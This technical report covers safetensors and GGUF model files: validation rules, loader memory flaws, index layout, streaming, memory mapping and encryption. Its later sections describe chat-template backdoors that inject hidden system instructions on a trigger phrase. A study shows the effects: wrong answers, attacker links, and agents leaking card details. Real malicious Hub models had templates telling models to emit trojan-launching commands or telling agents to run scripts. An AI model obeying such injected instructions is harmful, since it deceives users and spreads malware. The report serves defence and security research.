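Several findings arose because nobody had written down the format precisely. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended a full description and a public set of test files, so that developers could check that their loaders read files the same way. In the long term, they wanted Hugging Face to replace the JSON header with a custom binary one. Developers could then describe the whole format in the Kaitai Struct language and automatically generate parsers in different programming languages from that one description.

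They also asked for a version number and a file signature, which is a fixed series of bytes at the start of a file that identifies its format. (A digital signature identifies an author.) Safetensors files start with the header length, which the file's creator controls. An attacker can sometimes choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature, although the limit on header size rules out some signatures.

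Hugging Face followed the short-term advice about documentation, and by version 0.3.3, released in August 2023, it had written rules for duplicate names, empty tensors, unusual values and holes. But the current format still uses JSON and has no signature or version number. Hugging Face calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary" and defends it as human-readable and very quick to parse compared with loading the weights. The documentation leaves the exact subset of JSON to the parsing library and warns that unusual ways of writing numbers or text may stop working.

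Safetensors files are harder to identify because they have no signature. Casey and colleagues could recognise NumPy and HDF5 files by their first few bytes, but for safetensors they had to read the first eight bytes as a number and test whether that many bytes of valid JSON followed.

The lack of a version number matters more as the format grows. Hugging Face has added element types smaller than a byte, and an older loader that encounters one can only report an unknown type. The error doesn't show whether the file uses a newer version of the format or is invalid.

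If new files began with a signature, existing loaders could not read them. New loaders would have to accept both formats for years, and during that time an attacker could use the old one. The auditors were right that the best time to make the change was before wide adoption, but Hugging Face did not make it then.

A binary header might not have prevented much harm. The flaws that researchers have reported since the audit come from missing checks on sizes and types, which developers can forget with any header format. The public test files would probably have helped more.

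### Loaders with weaker checks

The format's guarantees apply only if the loader enforces them, and developers have written several loaders besides the reference one. One of these, *safetensors-cpp*, is for C++ programs. According to *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*, it multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow. It accepted the report's 128-byte test file, which the reference loader rejects.

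C++ does not stop a program from writing outside an array, so the consequences can be worse than in Rust. The report shows memory corruption in a small program written for the purpose, which reserved memory according to the wrong size and then filled it according to the shape. Whether a real application is vulnerable depends on how it uses the shape. Trail of Bits had found the same mistake in the reference library in 2023, and *tensor.rs* now includes two tests for it. But those tests would not have exposed the flaw in another loader. Without an overflow check, 64-bit multiplication gives sizes that don't match the offsets in the test files, so the loader would reject the files anyway. A test that catches the mistake needs a shape whose miscalculated size matches the offsets, as in the 128-byte file.

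The same project later added an interface for the C language. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a 75-byte file that declares a tensor of four million bytes but contains only four bytes of data. The function that fetches a tensor does not compare the declared size with the amount of data in the file. The full check is in a separate function, so a programmer who forgets to call it gets no protection. The reference loader avoids this problem by validating every file when it opens it.

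Another loader, fastsafetensors, crashes when the header contains an unknown element type, according to *fastsafetensors header DoS*. The crash also affects vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models on servers, if the operator has chosen that loader. Such a crash is easy to fix, but it can take a shared service offline.

In May 2026, *safetensors-poc* (Gachara, 2026) reported another unchecked multiplication in the reference library, in a *tensor.rs* function that creates a view of a tensor from a shape and some data. A program that uses the resulting view can crash. Gachara rates the flaw as high severity, 7.5 out of 10. That seems too high for anyone who only loads files, because the loading code in *tensor.rs* doesn't call this function and has already checked every shape. The flaw matters to programs that pass untrusted shapes to the function directly.

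A mathematical proof could in principle rule out such mistakes in a given loader. *Verified Security Gates*, a May 2026 blog post by d3banjan, proposes writing the permitted shapes and types in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and proving that the loader accepts only files that match. The post doesn't present a finished loader. Its diagram shows a proof shipped with each model, which seems unnecessary, since a proof about the loader would cover every file. The safetensors loop is short enough to be a good candidate, but the proof would also have to cover the JSON parser, which is much longer. The proof wouldn't apply to the other loaders that people use.

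### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On April 8, 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after PyTorch and related projects. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the source code repository, and other companies can help run the project (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The file format did not change, and Hugging Face's two main developers still lead the daily work.

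The more important news for security was a plan to use safetensors inside PyTorch. PyTorch's saving function still produces pickle files, which is a large part of why people keep making them. Luc Georges, one of the two developers, and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call the move a step towards a safe format "everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). But Hugging Face said only that PyTorch "may" use the format this way, and gave no date. Even if it does, safetensors could not replace every use of pickle, because it cannot store the custom objects that libraries such as flair save.

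Hugging Face also plans to let programs load tensors directly onto graphics processors, to give each processor only the weights it needs, and to formally support more kinds of compressed weights. Compression often stores numbers in blocks that share a scaling factor, so a tensor's size may no longer be simply the number of elements times the size of each. If Hugging Face adds such blocks as new element types, the validation rule will become more complicated, and every independent loader will have to be updated to match.

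A safetensors file contains neither the model's configuration nor its code, so the Linux Foundation's announcement overstates the format's benefit when it says that safetensors will help "Secure AI Model Execution".

### How many models use it

Published figures on safetensors adoption seem to conflict. In April 2026, Hugging Face called safetensors the default format for distributing models on the Hub and said tens of thousands of models used it. But Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on the Hub in February 2026 in *Learning From the Best*. Even 100,000 safetensors models would be less than 4 percent of that number.

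Part of the explanation is that "default" refers to the format used when a developer doesn't choose another, not the share of existing files that use it. "Tens of thousands" is also imprecise. And the total includes many repositories that nobody uses or that contain no model. Wu and colleagues found that only half of the 1.9 million repositories at least six months old were 300 MiB or larger. They excluded the smaller ones because these often had no model files, though this must have excluded some small models too.

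Other studies counted different things at different times.

| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | up to August 2024 | 4,889 changes to model files, in 1,032 repositories older than safetensors | 9% added a safetensors file |
| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% contained pickle, and 21% contained only pickle |
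| Qin and colleagues | July 2025 to June 2026 | new repositories with a similar number of downloads | 9.3% contained pickle |

The 9 percent in the first row is not a share of models, because a developer may update a model's files many times but needs to add a safetensors version only once. Casey and colleagues also report that 394 repositories, or 98.7 percent of those that had converted, kept their old PyTorch files. That implies that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories, or nearly 39 percent, had converted. All 1,032 began before safetensors existed, and the researchers chose only repositories updated in 2024, so the figure applies to maintained older models and not to the Hub as a whole.

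The other two rows count pickle, but a repository without pickle may use GGUF or one of many less common formats instead of safetensors. Guo (2026) studied 41 formats in samples of Hub models taken at 39 points in time. No figure in the table is a reliable estimate of safetensors' share of the whole Hub.

### What developers say about switching

Hugging Face runs a tool that converts models to safetensors and sends each result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Casey and colleagues found that accepted pull requests from this tool accounted for 95.7 percent of the changes that added safetensors files to the older repositories.

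However, owners had accepted only 13.9 percent of the tool's requests, which went to 35,094 repositories, and 83.5 percent were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent for 2023 to 30.6 percent for 2024. Owners accepted 93 percent of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff.

Neglect is at least as likely an explanation as distrust of the format or the tool, which Casey and colleagues suggest as a possible reason. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many requests probably went to people who had stopped looking at their repositories. Only 27 of the requests had comments from two or more people, so there is very little evidence about what the other owners thought.

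In those 27 discussions, the main worry was whether the converted model still worked. Some developers reported files that would not load, and others got worse results than before. The researchers also read 418 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face, where many people asked how to load or convert files. Some knew about the dangers of pickle and wanted to avoid them. One developer cared more about speed than security and recommended safetensors because it loaded much faster.

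Mistakes in conversion are a better explanation for the complaints about worse results than the format itself. Casey and colleagues take the complaints as a sign that the format may damage a model, but this is unlikely because a safetensors file stores the same numbers as raw bytes. One discussion points to tied weights, where two parts of a model share one set of numbers, as a probable source of the mistakes. PyTorch can save a single copy under two names, but safetensors forbids overlapping tensors to protect the loader's memory. A converter therefore has to store the numbers twice or leave out one of the names, and in the second case the model's code has to restore the link after loading.

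Converting a model to safetensors also doesn't protect everyone who downloads it, because nearly all owners keep the pickle file. According to Kellas and colleagues, repositories that offered both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month in March 2025, compared with just over 400 million for those that offered only pickle. Someone who uses a repository with both formats is safe from malicious pickle code only if their software loads the safetensors file.

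## Where a file keeps its index, and what that means for streaming

A safetensors file begins with its header, which serves as the index, so a loader can check the file's structure before it receives any weights. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) attributes several minor flaws to this order and proposes a derived format, tensorsafe, with the index at the end.

The post makes three complaints about safetensors. To write a file, a program has to go through the tensors twice, first to collect their sizes for the header and then to write the data. Every reader has to add the header's length to the offsets to find a tensor. And adding a tensor means rewriting the whole file, because a longer header moves everything after it.

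A tensorsafe file starts with a fixed-size header that has a signature and a version number, both of which the 2023 auditors had wanted for safetensors. The tensors come next, then the index, then the index's length. The program writing the file records each tensor's position as it goes and writes the index last. To add a tensor, it overwrites the old index with the new data and writes a new index after that data. The author can't think of any new downsides to this layout.

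### Four layouts

The post also discusses two other places for the index.

| Layout | Examples | Passes needed to write | Can a reader start before the file is complete? | Can it fetch one tensor alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index first | safetensors | two | yes, once it has the index | yes |
| Index last | tensorsafe, LevelDB (a database library) | one | only if it can request the end first | yes, if it can request the end first |
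| Index split up, each part beside its data | PNG images, WebAssembly | one | yes, one tensor at a time | only after finding its way past the earlier tensors |
| Index anywhere, with a pointer at the start | the WAD files of the game Doom | one, plus a correction to the pointer | only if the index comes early or it can request that part | yes, if it can jump to the index |

The two passes usually take less work than they appear to in the table. A program that saves a model already has the tensors' shapes and types in memory, so its first pass covers only a few hundred short descriptions, not the weights. The extra work is significant if the program can't determine a tensor's size until it has produced the data, for example because it compresses the weights to varying lengths.

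Having to rewrite the file is a bigger drawback on a local disk than on the Hub. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, cuts files into chunks and stores identical chunks only once. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that the content determines where each chunk ends, so most chunks stay the same when someone inserts bytes near the front. A developer who adds a tensor therefore has to upload little more than the new tensor and the changed header.

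A split index makes it awkward to read a single tensor, because the program would have to scan the entire file, according to mmapped.blog. If each description gives the length of its data, the program can jump from one description to the next, but it still needs a separate read for every tensor on the way. Hugging Face designed safetensors with this problem in mind, and warned that a program may have to access most of a file just to list tensors whose descriptions are spread through it.

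The pointer layout allows safe updates. A program appends the new data and a new index, then changes the pointer, so a crash halfway through leaves the old version intact. But the old index and any replaced tensors stay in the file as bytes that the new index doesn't cover. A checker would have to tolerate these gaps, which safetensors forbids.

ZIP combines two of the layouts. It describes each file just before the file's data and again in an index at the end, so programs can read the same archive differently if the two descriptions conflict. A format is easier to check if it records each fact only once.

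### A 16 GB download

Suppose a reader downloads the language model Qwen3-8B, which has 399 tensors, as a single file of about 16 GB at 100 MB a second. At roughly 100 bytes per tensor, the file's index would be about 40 kB long.

- index first: 0.04 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 0.0004 seconds
- index last: 16,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 160 seconds

If the index comes first, the reader can reject a malformed file almost at once, or reserve memory and put each tensor in place as it arrives. If it comes last, the reader has to store the bytes for 160 seconds without knowing which tensors they belong to.

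A reader can get an index at the end of a file without waiting for the whole file if the server accepts range requests, which ask for only part of a file. It requests the last few bytes to learn the index's length, then requests the index, and can then start on the tensors. Safetensors readers make the same two short requests at the start of the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch the first eight bytes and then the header, which is how the Hub displays a model's tensors without downloading the weights. With range requests, reading is about equally fast whether the index is at the start or the end.

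The statement therefore holds for files on disk and for servers that accept range requests, including the Hub's. It is wrong for a plain stream, such as a file that one program passes directly to another or a download from a server that only sends whole files.

Even then, putting the index at the end adds little to the total time. The download takes 160 seconds wherever the index is, and a reader that handles 5 GB a second needs about three more seconds to sort the bytes into tensors. The bigger drawbacks are that the reader needs 16 GB of temporary space, can't reject a malformed file until it has downloaded the whole file, and has to download everything even to load one tensor.

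### What a reader can verify during the stream

If the index comes first, a program can check the file's structure as soon as it has the header and the total length, which web servers usually send before the data. The program still has to count the bytes it receives, because the stated length may be wrong.

To check the weights themselves, the reader needs a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. A hash of the whole file can't be checked until the last byte has arrived, and by then a streaming loader may have put all 399 tensors in place.

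If each tensor has its own hash, a program can check the tensor as soon as all of it has arrived. Tensorizer, a format from the cloud company CoreWeave, puts its metadata at the front so that programs can stream tensors from a disk or a web server. vLLM has an option to verify the hash of each tensor in a Tensorizer file. Safetensors has no field for hashes, although a publisher could put them in the `__metadata__` strings.

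Hashes make a front index harder to write. The writer can't calculate a tensor's hash until it has the data, so it must either process every tensor before writing the header or leave space for the hashes and fill it in later. An end index avoids this, but a streaming reader then gets the hashes too late to check tensors as they arrive. Placing each hash directly after its tensor lets the writer work in one pass and the reader check each tensor on arrival, but it splits the index across the file.

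Xet uses smaller units than tensors. *XET* (Denis, 2026) describes chunks of about 64 KiB, each with its own 32-byte hash. The system hashes these hashes together in small groups, then repeats the process on the results until one hash remains, and derives the file's hash from that. The 16 GB file would have about 244,000 chunks, and a list of their hashes would take 7.8 MB. A reader that received this list first could check it against the file's hash, then test each chunk on arrival and stop at the first bad one.

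The download steps in Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* let a program process the pieces in order while the download continues. They require the program to compare each piece's length with the expected length, which detects missing data but not altered data of the same length.

None of these hashes helps if an attacker can supply the expected value, so the reader has to get that value from a trusted source or check a publisher's signature on it.

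### Memory mapping

Once a file is on a disk, a program can open it by memory mapping, which makes the file look like part of the program's memory. The operating system assigns a range of addresses to the file but reads nothing yet. When the program first uses one of those addresses, the processor raises a page fault. The operating system then reads the missing page, a block of a few kilobytes, and lets the program continue. Several programs can share the pages, and the system can drop unmodified ones when it needs the memory.

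Safetensors makes lazy loading simple because each tensor is one continuous block that a program can map directly. *DeepServe* (2025), which describes a system for running language models, uses the format for this reason.

Mapping works with any index that gives the tensors' positions, but graphics processors (GPUs) often need data to start at a multiple of some fixed number of bytes. Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025), in *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*, found public Llama and Bloom files whose headers had an odd number of bytes, which shifted all the tensors after them. Their loader has to copy those tensors again to correct the alignment. Tensorsafe puts its index after the data, so the index can't shift the tensors.

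Mapping also weakens a check made at loading time. Tests in *The Ingestion Tax* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that changes to a mapped file show up in the tensors. If another program can still write to the file, the weights in use may no longer be the ones that passed the check.

### Measured loading times

Loading can be slow even with a simple format. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* warns that a model with a trillion weights can take more than an hour to load from shared storage if the loader and the file system are badly set up.

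The index is rarely the cause of slow loading. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, measured 0.3 milliseconds to parse the header of a 3.72 GB model. Yoshimura and colleagues blame the standard safetensors loader for mapping tensors one by one into main memory and then copying each to the GPU. In their tests on a server with Nvidia A100 GPUs, the loader never read more than 5 GB a second, although the server's four solid-state drives could together deliver 28 GB a second.

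The fastsafetensors loader, a replacement for the standard one, uses the header to plan large transfers. It copies big blocks to the GPU without regard to tensor boundaries, then marks out the tensors there. It read the 128 GB Llama-70B model at up to 26.4 GB a second. Across five models, from 13 GB on one GPU to 328 GB on eight, it was 4.8 to 7.5 times as fast as the standard loader. It cut vLLM's startup time for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on one A100 from 7.29 to 3.67 seconds.

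More recent measurements also suggest that handling tensors separately slows loading. *FlashBoot* (2026) reports that existing loaders took 45 to 67 seconds to load one process's 217 GB share of a model, even with the files already in main memory. The connection to the GPU could have carried that much data in about 1.2 seconds. *InstantInfer* (2026) cuts the file into equal chunks and works out in advance which tensors each chunk contains, so a tensor becomes usable once its last chunk reaches the GPU.

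How much faster loading helps a user depends on what else the program does at startup. Yoshimura and colleagues found that loading took 92 percent of the startup time in one server program. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) found that it took only 7 to 10 percent in vLLM, which also spends time compiling the model and preparing the GPU. They also tested mostly smaller models. In their tests, Tensorizer loaded a model in 53 to 60 percent of the time safetensors took, so switching to it would shorten the whole startup by only about 3 to 5 percent.

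Si and colleagues tested memory mapping on an Apple M5 Max, whose GPU shares 128 GB of memory with the main processor. A 65 GB Qwen model took 37.95 seconds to produce its first token with the standard loader and 6.97 seconds with mapped weights. Most of the gain came from rearranging the model into one aligned file per tensor, since a version that copied the weights from those files instead of mapping them took 8.42 seconds.

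Sharing made a bigger difference. Two programs running the model at once from the same mapped pages produced 5.5 and 3.6 tokens a second. When each had its own copy, both fell below 0.1 because the copies didn't fit in memory. But mapping was 39 times slower on a computer with a separate graphics card, where the card had to fetch the weights over the connecting bus.

### Encrypting each tensor separately

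Encrypting a whole file would hide the index and make lazy loading impossible. CryptoTensors extends safetensors for companies that want to distribute a model without revealing its weights. It leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor with its own key. The header also contains these keys, encrypted with a master key that only authorised users can get.

Encryption doesn't change a tensor's length, so all the offsets still work. The loader can find one tensor, decrypt it and leave the rest alone. The header also has an authentication tag for each tensor, so the loader can detect altered data as it decrypts each one, without waiting for the whole file.

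The extra header data is about 0.25 kB per tensor, or 178 kB for the 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B. Zhu and colleagues found no significant effect on the speed of a running model, but loading a fully encrypted model took much longer.

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
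| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Most of this delay comes from the prototype rather than the encryption. When the researchers timed a tensor of about 300 MB, decryption took 13.5 percent of the loading time, and copying the data and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. At that speed, decrypting all of Qwen3-32B would take about 12 seconds, so a better loader could avoid most of the extra 104 seconds in vLLM. The loading times for the unencrypted files are also unusually short, probably because the files were already in memory. The test machine kept its models on a hard disk, which is too slow to deliver more than 60 GB in 7.6 seconds.

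Lazy loading still worked with an encrypted Qwen3-8B file. Time and memory use rose gradually as the researchers read more tensors, and the loader decrypted each tensor only once. A publisher can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them made saving the model about 5 percent slower.

The design makes the loader more complicated, though. An ordinary safetensors loader only does arithmetic on the header, but a CryptoTensors loader also evaluates access rules written in a policy language and may fetch keys from a web address given in the file. A stranger's file could therefore make the loader contact a server the stranger chose before it reads any weights. The header has a digital signature, but the loader finds the signing key through the same header, so the signature proves little unless the user has decided separately which keys to trust.

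## GGUF files, their templates and the malware found in them

GGUF files, like safetensors files, have their index before the weights. They also contain the model's settings, its tokenizer and usually its chat template, so one download is enough to run a model. Most people open these files with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, or with software built on it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted about 1.8 million GGUF files in some 180,000 Hub repositories in April 2026. Companies that train models usually release the full-size weights. Volunteers then quantize them (store each number in fewer bits), convert them to GGUF and publish the result. So a stranger often made the GGUF file, even when the model comes from a well-known company.

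### The layout

Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, describes five parts in this order:

| Part | Content | What a parser has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed header, 24 bytes | the letters GGUF, the version (now 3), the number of tensors, the number of metadata entries | whether a file of this length could hold that many |
| Metadata | entries with a name, a type and a value | the length of every name, text and array, and whether the type is one of the 13 allowed |
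| Tensor table | a name, shape, element type and offset for each tensor | names of at most 64 bytes, at most four dimensions, a known element type |
| Padding | zeros up to a multiple of the alignment, normally 32 bytes | whether the alignment is a valid number |
| Weights | the tensors' data, each padded to the alignment | whether every tensor lies inside the file |

In a GGUF file, every count and length comes before the data it describes, so a program can check the file in one pass. But it can't skip ahead, because metadata entries vary in size and it has to read each one to find the next. For example, the entry that sets the alignment takes 33 bytes: eight for the length of its name, 17 for the name `general.alignment`, four for the type and four for the value.

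The settings replace a separate configuration file. GGUF's predecessor, GGJT, stored them as a bare list of values, so adding one could break older software. GGUF solved that problem by giving each setting a name and a type, but its parser must handle 13 kinds of value, including nested arrays.

Including the tokenizer in the file prevents anyone from pairing the weights with the wrong one, but it also makes the metadata much longer. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is an array of 150,000 strings, each stored with its own length, and one wrong length makes the parser read everything after it from the wrong position.

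The chat template is easy to parse because it is just another string. The difficulty comes later, when the software runs it.

In practice, a reader can tell from the version number whether a GGUF file stores its numbers with the least or most significant byte first, because a 3 read in the wrong order becomes 50,331,648. The specification, however, says there is no way to tell.

### Memory errors in the loaders

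GGUF has a binary header, a signature and a version number, all of which the 2023 auditors wanted for safetensors. Its loaders have still had a series of memory errors.

In January 2024, Neil Archibald of the software company Databricks reported six flaws in GGML, the library that llama.cpp uses to read GGUF files. The loader used numbers from the file with almost no checks, as Archibald explains in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*. The developers fixed the flaws within a week.

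| Number taken from the file | What the loader did with it | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| count of metadata entries | multiplied it by the size of a record to reserve memory | overflow |
| count of tensors | the same | overflow |
| count of elements in an array | multiplied it by the size of an element | overflow |
| count of strings in an array | multiplied it by the size of a string record | overflow |
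| length of a string | added one and reserved that much memory | overflow |
| type of an array's elements | looked up the element size in a table | whether the table has such an entry |

In Archibald's test of the first flaw, each record took 48 bytes. The loader multiplied this by the number of records, but the result was too large for 64 bits and wrapped around to 224. The loader therefore reserved room for four records and then started writing more than a thousand.

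On February 26, 2024, Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported a flaw in how llama.cpp handles the tensor count in GGUF files (*llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability*). Its report *CVE-2024-21825* describes another flaw, in the handling of arrays and strings. Talos rated the severity of both flaws 8.8 out of 10.

Comparing each count with the number of bytes left in the file would have stopped five of the six. A metadata entry needs at least 13 bytes even with an empty name, so a one-megabyte file can't hold more than 77,000.

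The flaws of 2025 were harder to see. By then, llama.cpp's loader required each tensor to start where the previous one ended, as the safetensors loader does. It calculated that position by adding the tensors' padded sizes, but according to an advisory on GitHub, it did not check the sum for overflow. The advisory's test file declares two tensors whose sizes add up to 2⁶⁴ + 1,024 bytes. The sum wrapped around to 1,024, so the loader reserved only 1,024 bytes for both tensors and calculated an address for the second that was far outside that memory. A safetensors entry states both where a tensor begins and where it ends, so the same overflow would put the end before the beginning, which the safetensors loader rejects.

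Another 2025 flaw was in an existing length check. Before copying a token's text, llama.cpp compared the token's length with the space available, but only after converting the length to a smaller, signed number type, in which a very large value can turn negative. A negative length always passed the check, so the program copied the full token even if it didn't fit. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) lists version b5662 as the first with a fix.

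In 2026, a similar omission exposed servers that used Ollama, another popular program for running models, which has its own loader written in Go. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that before version 0.17.1 Ollama accepted files whose stated tensor sizes exceeded the size of the file. While quantizing such a model, the server read past the end of the data and stored other parts of its memory as weights. An attacker could then have the server upload the result, which might include other users' conversations or passwords for other services.

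The attacker needed no login, and The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the vulnerability likely affected more than 300,000 servers. Downloading only from trusted publishers would not have protected their operators, because the attacker sent the file directly to the server.

GGML's own C++ loader did not have this flaw. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post written by Suiche's AI agent, attributes the difference to a running count of the bytes left in the file. The C++ loader refuses any read larger than that count, and Ollama's developers had not carried the check over.

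Some loaders still handle bad files poorly. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) reports that a file can trigger an assertion in llama.cpp's reader in versions up to b5693. An assertion deliberately stops the program when it detects a condition that should be impossible. The entry scores the flaw as a loss of confidential data, which seems wrong if the program only stops.

### A program that runs before every reply

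A GGUF file that parses correctly can still be unsafe to use, because its chat template is a program. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and functions for handling text. Before each reply, the software runs the template on the whole conversation. The template labels each message with its author in the format the model learned during training, then joins the messages into one text. It may also add descriptions of the tools the model can use.

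Jinja2 was made for Python, and an unrestricted template can use ordinary Python objects to reach functions that run commands on the computer. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had this flaw until version 0.2.72 in May 2024. The server program SGLang had a similar flaw in 2026. infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* describes the SGLang case. Despite the title, malicious pickle files had been running code for years before it.

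A restricted template engine prevents this. Düzgün notes that runtimes written in C++ interpret templates with an engine that doesn't use Python, so there are no Python objects to misuse. But the engine can't stop a template from adding sentences to the conversation, because templates are meant to write text for the model. The chat window doesn't show the user the text that the template produced.

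Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in July 2025. It also warned that a repository's web page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

### Eighteen models and four inference engines

Fogel and colleagues tested how well such templates work. They left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to each template, which then worked like this:

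```
if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase:
    output = hidden instruction + normal text
otherwise:
    output = normal text
```

Without the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same text as from the original template, so testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor unless the tester happens to use the phrase. An attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims often type.

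The researchers used 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger, to make sure that neither the trigger nor the altered template had an effect on its own. In one experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to answer factual questions with plausible errors. In another, it told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. They also tested three of the models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks with tools.

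| Test | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's link, visible | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's link, hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link, encoded | 0% | 67% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| The same, Mistral-8B | at most 0.8% | 60.9% |
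| The same, Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8% | 19.2% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, so a reader unfamiliar with the subject would have had no reason to doubt them. When only the phrase or only the altered template was present, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

Qwen3-8B's lower result probably doesn't reflect resistance to the attack. In most failed attempts, the model focused on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning. In every successful attempt, its reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and prioritized it.

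The researchers repeated the tests on three models in four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates in the other three engines differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5 percent on average. This is expected, since all four run the template and pass the resulting text to the model.

The usual defences against hostile instructions look for them in web pages, emails and other material an agent reads. They had little effect here because the template puts its instruction in the system message, which the model treats as coming from its operator. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate on a second benchmark from 83 to 36.2 percent, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

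Fogel and colleagues also ran two realistic demonstrations. In one, an agent bought goods from a mock online shop. In all four runs with the trigger, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a coding agent added a script from an outside address to a web application and didn't mention it in its summary. The trials were small, but they show that if a model has tools, a template can do serious damage without escaping the template engine.

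### The malware of November 2026

In late November 2026, Düzgün found attackers using such templates on the Hub. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the November 26 scan covered every public model repository on the Hub, including 226,310 with GGUF files. Those files totaled 2.56 petabytes. According to 黃, Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, can check a file on the Hub by reading only its beginning and end. This presumably made it possible to cover so much data in a day.

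ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that 572,184 templates were examined. Five repositories, belonging to two accounts, were malicious. All five offered models that supposedly had their safety restrictions removed.

The first account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two received GGUF files on November 22 and 24. Each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its last tensor. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the program was compressed and had none of the byte patterns that scanners recognise.

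The program was a trojan, which gives an attacker control of a computer while hiding from its owner. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle, but it did nothing by itself.

At first, the chat templates in both files were normal. On November 26, Mir2k replaced them twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code. A user who copied that line into a Windows command window would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the early files already contained the trojan and lacked only the trigger, although 黃 describes them as completely clean.

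The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on November 21 and 22. The files had no hidden program, but when a user's message contained a common two-word phrase, the template added a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model obeyed. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

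By November 27, Mir2k's two models had been downloaded 1,488 and 458 times and timdedid's three models 482 times, for a total of 2,428 downloads. Düzgün's headline calls this more than 2,400 victims, but the article says that the number of downloads is not the number of people. Some of Mir2k's downloads also came before the templates changed, and loading one of these files did not infect a computer. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

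Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. Faisal and 黃 both put the download count at 2,807 shortly before that. A copy of timdedid's model was still available from Ollama's public library on November 29, with 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report. Removing a repository also doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

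### What a rule about every byte would have stopped

The safetensors loader rejects any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly. With a similar rule, llama.cpp would have rejected both of Mir2k's files. llama.cpp already checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended, so it would only need to compare the end of the last tensor, plus padding, with the length of the file. A hub could make the same check without downloading any weights.

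The rule would not have stopped timdedid, whose files had no extra bytes. It also would not have stopped Mir2k from using templates to tell users to run a command, which could have fetched the trojan from a website instead. GGUF also lets anyone define new metadata entries, so an attacker could store a program in one and still account for every byte. But an unfamiliar 11 MB entry would appear in the file's index, where a checker could flag it. Attackers can also hide a program in the weights.

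Switching to safetensors would stop attackers from hiding data after the last tensor, but safetensors repositories also contain chat templates, so users would still be exposed to malicious templates.

### Checking the templates

The Hub's scanners were not built to find either part of the attack. Before the November case, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with backdoored templates, and the Hub's automated scans flagged none of them. Those scans look for known malware, unsafe pickle files and other dangerous code, but a hostile template is ordinary text. The Hub's virus scanner checks only files smaller than 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and many language models are larger. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners found nothing in the November files either.

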